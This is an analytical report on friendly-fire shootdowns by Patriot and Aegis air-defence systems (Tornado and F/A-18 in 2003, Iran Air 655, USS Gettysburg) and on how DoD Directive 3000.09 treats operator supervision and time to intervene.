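In 2017, Patriot hit all five of its targets in flight tests of a later version, PDB-8. But DOT&E found that training "remained inadequate to prepare operators for complex Patriot engagements". It had found the same problem in user tests of the three earlier versions. A year later, DOT&E called the training shortfalls "long-standing" and reported new problems in how the system and its operators worked together.

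The five successful intercepts provide little evidence about whether a crew would recognise a friendly aircraft. DOT&E asked for future flight tests in which targets would be launched without warning at some point during a long period, which suggests that crews in earlier tests knew roughly when to pay attention. It also asked the Army to use soldiers with a realistic mix of abilities.

In its 2005 report *PATRIOT/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program (PATRIOT/MEADS CAP)*, DOT&E also asked the Army to test Patriot in joint exercises with large numbers of different aircraft. Such exercises would come much closer to the conditions of 2003 than firing at a few targets on a range. DOT&E still listed the request as unmet in 2017.

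Hawley attributes the slow progress largely to bureaucracy. When a test reveals faulty equipment, the programme manager must produce a "get well" plan before the Army releases the equipment to units, and an independent evaluator monitors the repairs. When a test reveals poor training, the evaluator can inform the commands responsible but cannot require them to act. He also says his team came under "enormous pressure" to support the release of PDB-6 on the promise of later fixes.

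### The dangerous middle ground

By 2017 Hawley had become more pessimistic. In *Patriot Wars* he wrote that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". Even if the crew have working controls, the battery will fire at the same targets as it would without them if they never recognise an error.

This description fits crews who approve whatever the computer recommends, as the crew that shot down the Tornado appears to have done, but not a crew that freezes in semi-automatic mode, because the battery does not fire if the crew does nothing.

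Hawley also placed Patriot in what the design researcher Donald Norman called the "dangerous middle ground" of automation. Patriot's computer makes too many mistakes to work without people, but it does so much of the work that people struggle to take over when it fails. Moving closer to full automation does not necessarily reduce the danger. In a hypothetical example, a computer mislabels 1 in every 1,000 friendly aircraft and the crew catches half of these errors, leaving 0.5 per 1,000 uncaught. Engineers then reduce the computer's errors by a third, to 0.67 per 1,000. If the crew comes to trust the improved computer and catches only a tenth of its errors, 0.6 per 1,000 go uncaught, which is more than before. Experiments have found that people do tend to check reliable automation less carefully.

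Hawley still thought automation necessary against a large missile attack. He wanted armies to use it prudently by accepting that it makes mistakes, training crews on difficult cases and redesigning systems in response to early tests with users. But he was "no longer sure" what adequate training for a supervisor would mean, and called reliable supervision of a complex automated system "an unreasonable performance expectation" in many respects. If he is right, the expert crews his team recommended in 2004 would make fewer mistakes, but a commander still could not count on them to catch the computer's mistakes.

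### Crews or equipment?

The emphasis on trust and training can seem unfair to the crews, because terms such as "automation bias" and "lack of vigilance" direct attention to the soldiers' state of mind when the equipment was also at fault. In both shootdowns the computer displayed a missile symbol, and testers had known for years that it could misclassify aircraft. The crews were often inexperienced, but the battery that shot down the Tornado also lacked a data link and Mode 1 codes, which training could not have supplied. Faults in the equipment lasted well beyond the war. DOT&E reported that during ground tests of PDB-6.5, Patriot misclassified some targets and engaged some that it should have left alone. Reducing false tracks was still one of the goals of PDB-8, which the Army was testing in 2017.

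Hawley largely agrees that the crews were not to blame. He traces their errors to decisions that developers, software engineers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier, and says that the operators did what the Army had taught them. He also criticizes his own profession, the Army's specialists in human performance. He wrote in 2007 that they had studied Patriot for 20 years and had "missed the elephants in the middle of the room." He meant that operators were losing effective control of the system and needed much more expertise.

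Hawley disagrees with the critics about the remedy. Developers had kept looking for technical solutions to misclassification, such as more artificial intelligence, while the computer and crew together remained unreliable. They had assumed that operators would make up for the computer's known errors, but no one had tested whether they could. Hawley sees the crew as part of the system, so to him a study of their training is also a study of the system's faults.

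This is a good answer to the charge that Hawley blames soldiers, but it does not fully justify his recommendations, which concentrate on command and expertise. The British board also wanted tighter criteria for classifying missiles. A computer that does not mistake a descending Tornado for a missile protects the aircraft even when the crew is tired or new. Hawley's own doubts about human supervision make such a technical fix more important.

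He also found that calling something a training problem could protect the equipment from criticism by making a design fault look like a shortcoming of the soldiers. When tests of Patriot showed that operators were struggling, officials most often dismissed the results as isolated training issues that units could deal with later. Most of the time, nobody dealt with them, so the soldiers did not get the training.

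The loss of the F/A-18 could count as a failure of training or of system design. Better training might have taught the tactical director what readying the launchers would do, but an order to get ready should not launch a missile.

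## Do the Navy's Aegis ships and later shootdowns point to a better arrangement?

The US Navy's Aegis combat system, used on cruisers and destroyers, tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and guides Standard Missiles against them. Like Patriot, it can launch with or without a person's consent. Because the Navy operates under different rules, comparing the two systems could help show whether the Army's rules and training caused the 2003 shootdowns. One Aegis cruiser mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and another mistakenly shot down an American fighter in December 2024. In both cases a captain appears to have decided to fire.

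### Similar machines under different rules

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares Patriot and Aegis. It describes the Army's approach as a bias towards the system and the Navy's as a bias towards the human.

An Aegis crew sets up automatic behaviour in advance through rules, which the Navy calls "doctrine", that the computer applies. The crew can switch on the identification rules separately or together. One sends IFF queries to everything in a chosen area. Another labels tracks as friend, unknown or hostile based on their location, speed, course and IFF replies. A third removes tracks that look like weather or other clutter.

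Two further rules govern firing. Under *Auto SM*, the computer picks out threatening targets and alerts the crew, who must order the engagement. Under *Auto-Special*, it fires at any threat that meets set conditions unless someone stops it. These rules closely match Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes. Patriot crews can also automate identification without automating firing, so crews of both systems have much the same choices.

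The larger difference is in how the services use the two systems. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, while the Navy preferred to leave decisions to its sailors. Several qualified officers and enlisted sailors help identify a track on an Aegis ship, whereas a Patriot battery has two people at its consoles. The Aegis crew can identify tracks by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode.

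Kahn and colleagues also quote a 1991 Navy training manual that warned sailors their IFF equipment might be faulty. Sailors were to send as many aircraft as possible to a contact that did not reply, but if time was short, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." A crew following that rule would probably have fired on the Tornado too.

The comparison relies mainly on manuals and guidance, which show what each service wanted its crews to do. It doesn't measure whether Aegis crews question their computers more often than Patriot crews do. Kahn and colleagues also don't say who aboard a ship is allowed to switch on *Auto-Special*.

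The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) gives some idea of a captain's authority. The captain of USS Vincennes signed the ship's battle orders, decided which officers sat where and gave the order to fire. According to the report, a rapid-fire gun that the ship carried as a last defence against missiles was in automatic mode with "hold fire" on. Commanders in Iraq later took a similar precaution when they left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby.

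### Flight 655: good data and a wrong decision

On 3 July 1988, Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. The crew mistook the Airbus for an Iranian F-14 fighter and fired two missiles at it, killing all 290 people on board.

The crew's time to decide depends on when one starts counting. The ship first detected the airliner seven minutes and five seconds before Captain Will Rogers decided to fire. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, wrote in an endorsement of the report that Rogers had known of a possible threat for about four of those minutes. Crist put the "actual decision window" at less than one minute, because Rogers had to choose as the aircraft came within ten miles. The accounts of the Tornado's loss may also differ because they start counting at different points.

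The first serious error concerned IFF. The airliner's transponder sent an ordinary air traffic code from take-off until the missiles hit. But an operator on Vincennes also picked up a military code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The operator's equipment accepted replies only from a chosen distance, which did not update automatically as the target moved. The distance was set to cover the area around Bandar Abbas, where the airport was also a military airfield, so the code may have come from an aircraft on the ground. The operator announced that the aircraft was an F-14, and only one officer is known to have suggested that it was an airliner.

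The crew then got the aircraft's altitude wrong. Flight 655 climbed steadily to about 13,500 feet, and the ship's radar measured the climb correctly. But in the last half-minute before the decision, the sailor who kept the command team informed reported that the aircraft was descending. The officer advising Rogers on air defence passed this on as fact. According to Crist, a glance at that officer's console would have shown that the aircraft was climbing. The large screens Rogers was using could not show altitude in real time.

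Investigators asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist why people had reported the opposite of what their instruments showed. The specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who is certain what is happening rejects information that doesn't fit. The sailor was sure an F-14 was attacking and not answering warnings, and an attacking fighter might well dive.

The crew also treated silence as a sign of hostility, as the Patriot crew did with the Tornado. Vincennes sent repeated radio warnings and got no answer. According to the report, the standard warnings did not make clear which aircraft the ship was addressing, so an airline pilot who heard one might not have known to reply. Recent experience may also have encouraged the mistake, since 125 of the 150 challenges that American ships issued in the month before went to Iranian military aircraft and two went to airliners.

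### Waiting without checking

Rogers's air-defence adviser recommended firing when the aircraft was 20 miles away, but Rogers waited because the ship had detected no electronic emissions that supported the F-14 identification. He decided to fire at about nine miles. The aircraft was covering five or six miles a minute, so waiting gave him roughly two more minutes.

The British board thought that waiting would probably have saved the Tornado. In Rogers's case, the delay gave the crew time to add a false report of a dive to the evidence for an attack. Rogers was focused mainly on the gunboats. One of his ship's two main guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so sharply to aim the other that books and loose equipment fell onto the floor.

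Rogers practised what the Navy calls command by negation, in which subordinates act on their own judgment unless the commander stops them. This resembles a veto over automation, except that the commander supervises people rather than a machine. Rogers still had to order the launch, but he let his team build the picture of the air battle on which he based that order.

For operations in the Gulf, Rogers had also moved his best air-defence officer to the seat beside him, and a less experienced officer took over the old post. Crist wrote that the change "in effect denied a double check" on the information coming from the air-defence team.

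The Vincennes crew had more varied training than the Patriot crews, who had spent 12 years preparing mainly for ballistic missiles. In an exercise off the Philippines two months before they shot down the airliner, the Vincennes crew had to pick out attacking aircraft among other military flights and normal air traffic. The ship deployed early and missed two exercises that others normally completed before going to the Gulf, but the investigation still judged its training satisfactory. Practice with mixed traffic didn't prevent this mistake, although it may have prevented others.

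The official report doesn't support Kahn and colleagues' claim that Aegis correctly identified Flight 655 as a civilian aircraft and that the crew failed to recognise this. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis had collected accurate data, but that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify a type of aircraft, which was "still a matter for human judgment". The ship's first label for the track was "unidentified assumed hostile". The airliner's genuine IFF code did not prove it was civilian, because Iranian military aircraft sometimes used the same mode.

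Crist thought the false report of a dive "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that it had been decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked and many other uncertainties remained. Crist's view seems more plausible, because Rogers had held off for lack of supporting evidence and the report appeared to supply some.

Crowe nevertheless concluded that, given what Rogers believed, he had "no other prudent or responsible course". Crowe also wanted the large screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and he wanted a senior officer to confirm important reports that arrived just before a decision to fire. Both changes would help a captain use accurate information that the ship already has.

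### USS Gettysburg and the returning fighters

In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was protecting the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea from missiles and drones launched by the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. According to The War Zone's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*, Gettysburg had one of the most modern versions of Aegis in service and much better sensors than Vincennes had in 1988. Its crew still mistook two American F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier for anti-ship cruise missiles.

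U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) announced the findings almost a year later. The Navy heavily redacted the 152-page investigation, but Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reconstructs much of the night from it.

Link 16, the network on which ships and aircraft share their positions, failed for about three hours that evening. The Houthis responded to American air strikes sooner than expected, and commanders reassigned some of the returning strike aircraft to defend the ships. This surprised Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to voice concern. People on Gettysburg later came to believe all the friendly aircraft had landed, but two were still flying and appeared as "unknown".

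Gettysburg fired one missile at each of them between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. GMT on 21 December (22 December in the Red Sea). The two crew members in the first jet saw the launch and assumed the target was a drone. They saw the missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet, whose pilot had switched on the afterburners. The ship also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

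The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* gives several reasons why the crew had poor information about the aircraft around them. The ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had been failing intermittently, but the sailors on duty did not know that it wasn't working. The crew had reduced radar coverage to let a helicopter land and restored it only shortly before the engagements. A radar plane overhead also had trouble with its radar. The Navy later found that the IFF software problem affected other types of ship.

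The Tornado case involved similar failures, but the Patriot crew knew their battery had no data link of its own. Gettysburg's crew had the equipment and wrongly believed it was working, so they probably gave an "unknown" label more weight than it deserved.

The investigation refers to Captain Hodges's "decision to engage", which suggests that Aegis needed consent to fire. Neither Air Force Times nor The War Zone names the firing mode or says how many seconds Hodges had to decide. Fortune (2024) reported that earlier Houthi attacks had sometimes left sailors only seconds to decide, but that doesn't establish how long Hodges had.

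Navy investigators concluded that sailors across the strike group, the carrier and the ships protecting it, had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). Hindsight makes such findings easier to reach, an objection Hawley raised when an Army board faulted the officer involved in the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown. The Navy's finding is easier to believe because it covers the whole group, and people outside Gettysburg could have known that friendly aircraft were still coming in to land even if the captain did not.

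Investigators blamed Hodges most heavily and called his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). They also criticised people throughout the chain of command for relying too much on the ship's technology. Kahn and colleagues had published their contrast between the services a month before the shootdown. The Navy's preference for human decisions evidently didn't stop this crew from trusting a faulty picture.

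Hodges left the ship in January 2025. *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident* (2025) describes a change of command at the end of his tour, though Air Force Times reported that he "was relieved", which can sound like a dismissal.

### The people who could have stopped the second shot

After the first launch, others in the strike group had a chance to intervene. On the carrier, the group's legal officer noticed that what the crew had identified as a missile was marked with symbols for friendly aircraft. A voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." But for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement, the battle watch captain, who oversaw operations for the group's staff, gave no order to stop.

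The investigation found that the admiral commanding the group should have prevented the shot at the second jet, Task & Purpose reported. The admiral had the authority, but at most about a minute passed between the two shots. In that time, someone had to connect the friendly symbols or the radio call with what Gettysburg was doing, tell a person with authority and get an order to the cruiser. An order later in the five minutes would have been too late for the second jet but could still have protected the third.

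The Navy expects sailors to speak up firmly when they think someone is making a mistake, which it calls "forceful backup". Investigators found too little of it on Gettysburg. The cruiser had also had little practice working with the rest of its strike group, having spent only seven of the previous 45 days with it. Their earlier joint training included a two-day group sail, after which one official complained, "We never really got a chance to learn from the integration."

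The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies and started 15 training initiatives, officials told The War Zone. Repairs to IFF should help crews recognise friendly aircraft. More joint training should help people on different ships question one another in time, but the amount spent doesn't show how well either will work.

### Comparing the cases

Two other recent incidents add little to the comparison. The War Zone reported that a German warship fired on a US Reaper drone in the Red Sea in February 2024 and failed to bring it down, but the report did not describe the firing mode or the operators' actions. Aviation Week's *Friendly Fire Caused U.S. Air Force F-16 Crash Near Iran* says US Central Command attributed the loss of an F-16 near Iran on 4 December 2026 to friendly fire. Another US aircraft reportedly targeted the F-16, so its loss doesn't belong with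 shootdowns by ships or ground batteries.

The table includes Alpha Battery, the Patriot unit that reportedly held its fire in 2003, because a list of only shootdowns would leave out crews who caught an error.

| Case | System | Consent or veto | Time available | Independent evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight 655, 1988 | Aegis | Captain's consent | About 4 minutes' warning, with under 1 minute for the final decision | Radar altitude contradicted the spoken report, but officers did not check it | Airliner destroyed, 290 dead |
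| Tornado, 2003 | Patriot | Probably crew's consent | About 1 minute | No direct data link and no Mode 1 codes | Aircraft destroyed, 2 dead |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Patriot | Veto, which an officer lifted unintentionally | Probably seconds once the launchers were ready | Little; the other battery used the same kind of radar and software | Aircraft destroyed, 1 dead |
| Alpha Battery, 2003 | Patriot | Unknown | Longer, because the battery was further back | No known outside source, but the crew examined the flight data | Crew held fire |
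| Gettysburg's first target, 2024 | Aegis | Apparently captain's consent | Enough, according to investigators | Others in the strike group had useful information | Jet destroyed, both crew survived |
| Gettysburg's second target, 2024 | Aegis | Apparently captain's consent, with a veto for the admiral | At most about 1 minute after the first shot | Friendly symbols on the carrier and a radio call | Missile narrowly missed |

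In the three shootdowns where a person apparently gave consent, better evidence would have required different things. The Patriot battery needed the missing data link and IFF codes. On Vincennes, an officer needed to look at the console. Gettysburg needed working equipment and better communication with people on other ships.

### How much six cases can show

The Vincennes case alone is enough to show that a weapon can kill the wrong people even when it needs a person's order to fire, and that a larger team does not guarantee a better decision. The Gettysburg case very probably supports both points, and the Tornado case probably supports the first.

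The cases also support the situation-specific trust that Hawley and colleagues recommended, rather than a general rule to trust either the computer or the crew. A Patriot crew that distrusted the missile symbol might have saved the Tornado, while officers on Vincennes needed to trust the altitude on their consoles more than what a colleague was telling them.

Setting firing rules in advance might have helped in the case of Flight 655. If a commander had allowed Aegis to fire automatically only at objects flying low and fast over the sea, the airliner, at more than 13,000 feet and climbing, would not have met that condition. But Rogers could still have ordered a launch himself, and Aegis would not have fired automatically at a real fighter attacking from the same height. A rule broad enough to cover fighters might cover airliners too, much as Patriot's broad missile criteria covered a descending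 Tornado.

These cases can't establish whether Aegis or Patriot is safer. Two of Patriot's 11 engagements in 2003 were against friendly aircraft. Even if each engagement had the same independent chance of being a mistake, a standard 95% confidence interval for that chance would run from about 2% to 52%. In the Red Sea, the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times by the night Gettysburg fired on two friendly jets. Patriot's two in 11 can't be compared with two in 200 for the Navy, because the 200 are attempted attacks, not decisions by a ship to fire. Gettysburg also fired on both jets as part of one continuing mistake, so they don't count as two independent errors.

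A fair comparison of Aegis and Patriot would require knowing how many friendly aircraft came within range of each system and how often crews had to decide about them. The systems also faced different threats, and their crews differed in size and in access to outside information. If Aegis had a lower error rate, any of these differences might explain it.

Investigators study disasters much more closely than occasions when a crew holds its fire. The day before Vincennes shot down Flight 655, the crew of another American ship, USS Halsey, warned away an Iranian F-14 that they considered a possible threat. The official report covers the encounter in one sentence and doesn't explain how the crew decided a warning was enough.

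## What does Directive 3000.09 require, and does it set a minimum time to intervene?

Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, sets no minimum time for an operator to intervene. Neither the 2012 original nor the 2023 revision gives a number of seconds or a formula for calculating one. The closest provision is a definition under which the operator of a supervised weapon must be able to stop it "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Officials and commanders have to decide what that means for each weapon.

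The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) was issued nine years after the Patriot shootdowns, and the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced it. One purpose of both versions is to reduce "unintended engagements", meaning the use of force against people or objects that the operators did not intend to attack. The losses of the Tornado and the F/A-18 were unintended engagements in this sense, since the Patriot crews thought they were destroying missiles. The 2012 definition covered only force that caused damage. The 2023 definition drops that condition, so it would also cover a near miss like USS Gettysburg's second shot.

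The Department added in 2023 that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and that the goal is not to avoid firing altogether. Patriot's designers would therefore have to weigh friendly aircraft shot down against enemy missiles missed, but the directive does not set an acceptable ratio between the two.

### Whose judgment, and when

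The central rule in both versions is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". "Appropriate" has never had a clear definition, as Liang noted in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service thinks the directive calls for "broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where, and why" to use a weapon, but does not require manual control of it, as Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold report in *The NDAA* (2026). On this reading, a person could study the situation, decide to deploy the weapon and then let it operate by itself.

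On that reading, much of the human judgment in a Patriot engagement comes before any track appears, when commanders choose the battery's site, firing mode and weapons control status. The operator's veto is only one part of the judgment the directive requires, so giving the operator little time to veto does not necessarily violate it.

The best argument for Sayler's reading is that the directive permits weapons that choose their own targets. If a person had to judge every target, no such weapon could comply, and the directive's procedure for approving them would be pointless. But the rule names operators as well as commanders, and the directive says displays should help operators make "informed and appropriate decisions regarding the engagement of targets". That would be an odd aim if all the important decisions came earlier. Sayler's reading is more convincing as a general account of what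 the policy permits, but it is less helpful for a weapon like Patriot, whose designers rely on the operator to catch the computer's errors.

### Who selects the target

The directive classifies weapons mainly by whether an operator selects the targets. With a *semi-autonomous* weapon, the computer may find, track, identify and rank potential targets and time the shot, as long as the operator keeps control of the decision to select each target. An *autonomous* weapon, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".

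Some autonomous weapons have a supervisor who can override them. The Department calls these *operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems*, and in 2012 called them "human-supervised". Their design must let operators stop engagements before the damage becomes unacceptable, even if the weapon has failed.

In 2023 the Department also clarified that an operator may select a "specific target group", such as one particular flight of enemy aircraft, but that a whole class of targets or a model of aircraft doesn't qualify as one. A soldier who activates a weapon to shoot at any ballistic missile that appears has therefore not selected the targets, and the weapon counts as autonomous.

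The directive's definition of a supervised weapon includes the ability to stop an engagement, but the directive does not require this ability for every autonomous weapon. Senior officials could in principle approve one that nobody supervises during an attack. All weapons under the directive need clear procedures for switching their functions on and off. Those that use AI must also follow the Department's ethical principles for AI, which include being able to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. None of these rules includes a time limit either.

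### A deadline without a number

By definition, a supervised weapon lets its operator intervene before damage becomes unacceptable, but the definition doesn't say when that opportunity must begin. Suppose, using invented times, that a display shows an engagement 15 seconds before launch and the interceptor then takes 25 seconds to reach its target. The operator has nearly 40 seconds to prevent the damage if the missile can be ordered to destroy itself, and 15 if it can't. A faster weapon with later warnings might leave 3 seconds without breaking any numerical rule.

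The officials who apply the definition have to decide what damage is unacceptable. If a gun is firing at dozens of incoming drones, an operator might notice one wrong shot and stop the rest, and a reviewer could reasonably accept that. A single Patriot interceptor can destroy a crewed aircraft, so the operator has to act before the first hit. The definition could be read as accepting the loss of one aircraft but not a second, though few commanders would want to defend that reading.

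It is also unclear whether the "ability to intervene" means only a working override or includes enough information to know when to use it. The directive's definition of failure supports the broader reading, because it includes software errors and faulty interaction between people and machines as well as malfunctions. If a computer mislabels an aircraft, the override may still work, but the operator must realise the label is wrong to know to use it. But the directive defines a supervised weapon by what its designers provide, so a reviewer could conclude that a clear display and a working override are enough.

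A separate rule limits how long an attack may last, but it doesn't set a minimum time for the operator to think. The weapon must finish an engagement within a timeframe consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator. In 2023 the Department added a geographic area and other operational limits. The rule is most useful for weapons such as a drone that circles for hours looking for a target, because the situation below may change after launch. A Patriot interceptor would easily comply, because it hits or misses so soon after launch.

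The 2012 version also barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from starting to select their own targets if they lost contact with their operators. The Department of Defense left this rule out of the 2023 version. The rule would not have covered the battery that shot down the Tornado, because its operators were sitting at its consoles and the only data link they lacked was to their battalion.

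### Displays, testing and training

The display rules are more specific, and one addition from 2023 closely matches the F/A-18 case. The display should be easy for trained operators to understand, for example by showing "what actions operators need to perform and which actions the system will perform". In Hawley's account of the shootdown, the tactical director ordered the launchers to ready as a preparation, not realising that the automatic mode would then fire them. A display built to the 2023 rule should have warned that making a launcher ready would launch a missile.

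Displays must also give "transparent feedback on system status". This would tell an operator that the battery is in automatic mode or that its IFF equipment has failed, which Gettysburg's crew did not know. It might not show how weak the evidence is that a particular track is a missile. Another rule added in 2023 might help, because it requires technologies and data sources that "relevant personnel" can understand, audit and explain. If that term includes the crew, they could argue that they should be told how broad the missile criteria are, but if it covers only engineers and testers, the crew might still not be told, as in 2003.

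The testing rules require rigorous checks of hardware and software, and realistic trials against enemies who adapt. After a software change, testers have to make sure that it has not weakened important safety features. The rules mention enemy countermeasures several times but not friendly air traffic, which was the hazard in Iraq and which any realistic test of Patriot would need to include. Five years after the directive took effect, DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, was still waiting for the joint exercises with many aircraft that it had requested.

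Since 2023, the armed services must also watch for changes in a weapon's surroundings that call for new tests. Crowding many Patriot radars into one theatre, as the Army did in 2003, would be such a change. But the Department of Defense also became more modest in 2023 about what testing can achieve. It wrote that its measures would provide "sufficient confidence" that weapons functioned as anticipated, whereas in 2012 it had written that they would "ensure" this. The new wording is more realistic but easier to satisfy.

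Both versions also require the services to certify that operators have the training to exercise appropriate judgment, and to review that training periodically so that crews understand what the automation can and cannot do. These duties were already in force when DOT&E found in 2017 that Patriot training was inadequate for complex engagements. The finding is evidence that requiring certification does not by itself ensure that crews are well trained. It does not prove that the Army broke the directive, which sets no pass mark or minimum number of training hours.

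### Senior review and its exemption

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. Under the 2023 version, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second.

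At the first review, officials check whether the design allows for appropriate human judgment and keeps engagements within the intended time and area. They must also verify that it "accounts for risks to non-targets", a check that the 2012 version did not list. Before fielding, they must see evidence that people can exercise that judgment with the actual displays, procedures and training. Testers must also have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This could matter because Patriot's operational tests had revealed misclassified tracks before 2003, and developers had not fully corrected the problem.

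The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 version of the directive did not let the deputy secretary waive the legal review that is part of the senior review. The 2023 waiver clause omits that exception, although another paragraph still requires the services to carry out legal reviews.

A supervised weapon can be exempt from senior review if its purpose is "local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". A saturation attack uses so many weapons that the defenders struggle to deal with them all. In 2012 the exemption covered the static defence of crewed installations and the onboard defence of crewed platforms, such as ships. In 2023 the Department extended it to networked defences, which need not be at the installation or on the platform they protect, and to the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels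 on operations.

An exempt weapon must still follow the rules on human judgment, displays, testing and training. Under the 2023 version, acquisition rules should also require officials to document why a weapon is exempt. But exempt weapons defend against fast or massed attacks, so they are likely to give operators some of the shortest times to intervene. A separate review of that time would be most useful for these weapons. The case for the exemption is that people under attack may die if the weapon has to wait for an operator's consent, and that the operator can at least override it.

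### Where Patriot fits

The Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. Patriot's category depends on how the crew has set it up, and the directive's definitions point to these answers:

| Patriot set-up | Who selects the target | Likely category |
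|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic mode | The operator, usually from the computer's recommendations | Semi-autonomous |
| Automatic mode | The computer | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Automatic mode with launchers on standby | The computer, but nothing can launch until someone readies a launcher | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Weapon Safe, the feature added after the war | The operator, by consenting to each engagement | Semi-autonomous |

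Putting the launchers on standby delays the shot but does not let an operator choose the target. On the night Nathan White died, the computer had already selected the target when the tactical director ordered the launchers readied.

Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous depends on who controls the decision, not on how much thought goes into it. The crew that shot down the Tornado probably had to consent to the launch. If so, the Patriot was working as a semi-autonomous weapon, even though the crew relied on the computer's label. The directive's rules on displays and training, among others, are meant to make consent informed, but a weapon does not become autonomous because its operator is poorly informed.

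For senior review, the directive treats a weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes as autonomous. Patriot has both, so it can't use the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons and would have to qualify for the one for supervised local defence. The Army fielded Patriot decades before the directive, and the original system had long since passed both points at which a review takes place. But a modification of an older autonomous weapon needs senior review unless its intended use is exempt, so the local-defence exemption could determine how closely senior officials examine a Patriot upgrade.

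#### Is a battery that moves with the troops "static defense"?

A Patriot battery guarding an air base is an easy case because the base is a staffed installation, ballistic missile attacks are time-critical, and since 2023 the directive has not required the battery to be on the base.

The battery that shot down the Tornado was watching for missiles aimed at ground troops. That role is harder to classify, because the directive defines neither "static defense" nor "installation". A Patriot battery's defence is always static in the sense that the battery has to stop and set up before it can fight, but the phrase refers to the defence of installations. A division advancing through the desert is not an installation, though a camp where it stops for several days might be.

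The 2023 version also exempts the networked defence of platforms with people on board. The directive's glossary uses "platform" for land vehicles as well as ships and aircraft, so a Patriot protecting a column of tanks could arguably qualify. The 2012 version exempted only onboard defence of such platforms, and a Patriot is not on board the tanks. Neither version clearly covers soldiers on foot in open country.

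A battery defending itself against an anti-radiation missile has a stronger case for the directive's exemption from senior review, because its control station is crewed and the crew has very little time to respond. The Patriot system had misclassified the Tornado as this type of missile.

The distinction affects not only weapons buyers but also commanders, who must not use a weapon outside the exemption without specific senior approval. If a battery on the move falls outside it, a commander would need that approval to use automatic mode. In a doubtful case, the sensible course would be to stay in semi-automatic mode. The directive's flow chart supports this, since it excuses a weapon "only intended to be used" as a semi-autonomous one, but the main text is stricter and excuses only weapons without an autonomous mode.

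#### Is a crewed aircraft a "materiel" target?

The 2012 exemption did not allow supervised weapons to select humans as targets. The 2023 version allows them to select only "materiel" targets, a term the directive takes from the Department's military dictionary. In ordinary military usage, materiel means equipment, which includes aircraft, with or without a crew.

On that reading, an automatic Patriot could shoot at an enemy bomber and remain exempt, because the computer selects the aircraft, not the people in it. The wording doesn't exclude crewed aircraft, although excluding them would be sensible because destroying one will very probably kill its crew. The Department specified that the installations and platforms a weapon may defend have people in them, so it could also have limited the exemption to uncrewed targets.

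Even the stricter reading would not have saved the aircrew in 2003. The computer displayed both aircraft as missiles, which are materiel on any reading. The exemption depends on the military's intended targets, so it still applies when the computer misclassifies an aircraft. Protection against such mistakes has to come from the directive's rules on testing, displays and training.

### The revision ordered in June 2026

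On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and called for a review every year after that. No revised directive appears to be public as of early December, so the 2023 version is the latest available. The Department may have finished a new version without releasing it, and no public information shows how a revision would treat an operator's ability to intervene.

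The memorandum gives only general instructions. It calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for rigorous testing and for systems that are reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as being able to monitor a system's workings and results and to "take corrective action as needed". This is looser than the directive's definition of a supervised weapon, because a correction made after the damage could satisfy it. If the revision copied the looser wording, it would be easier to defend giving operators a useless veto. The directive could keep its existing definition and still comply with the memorandum.

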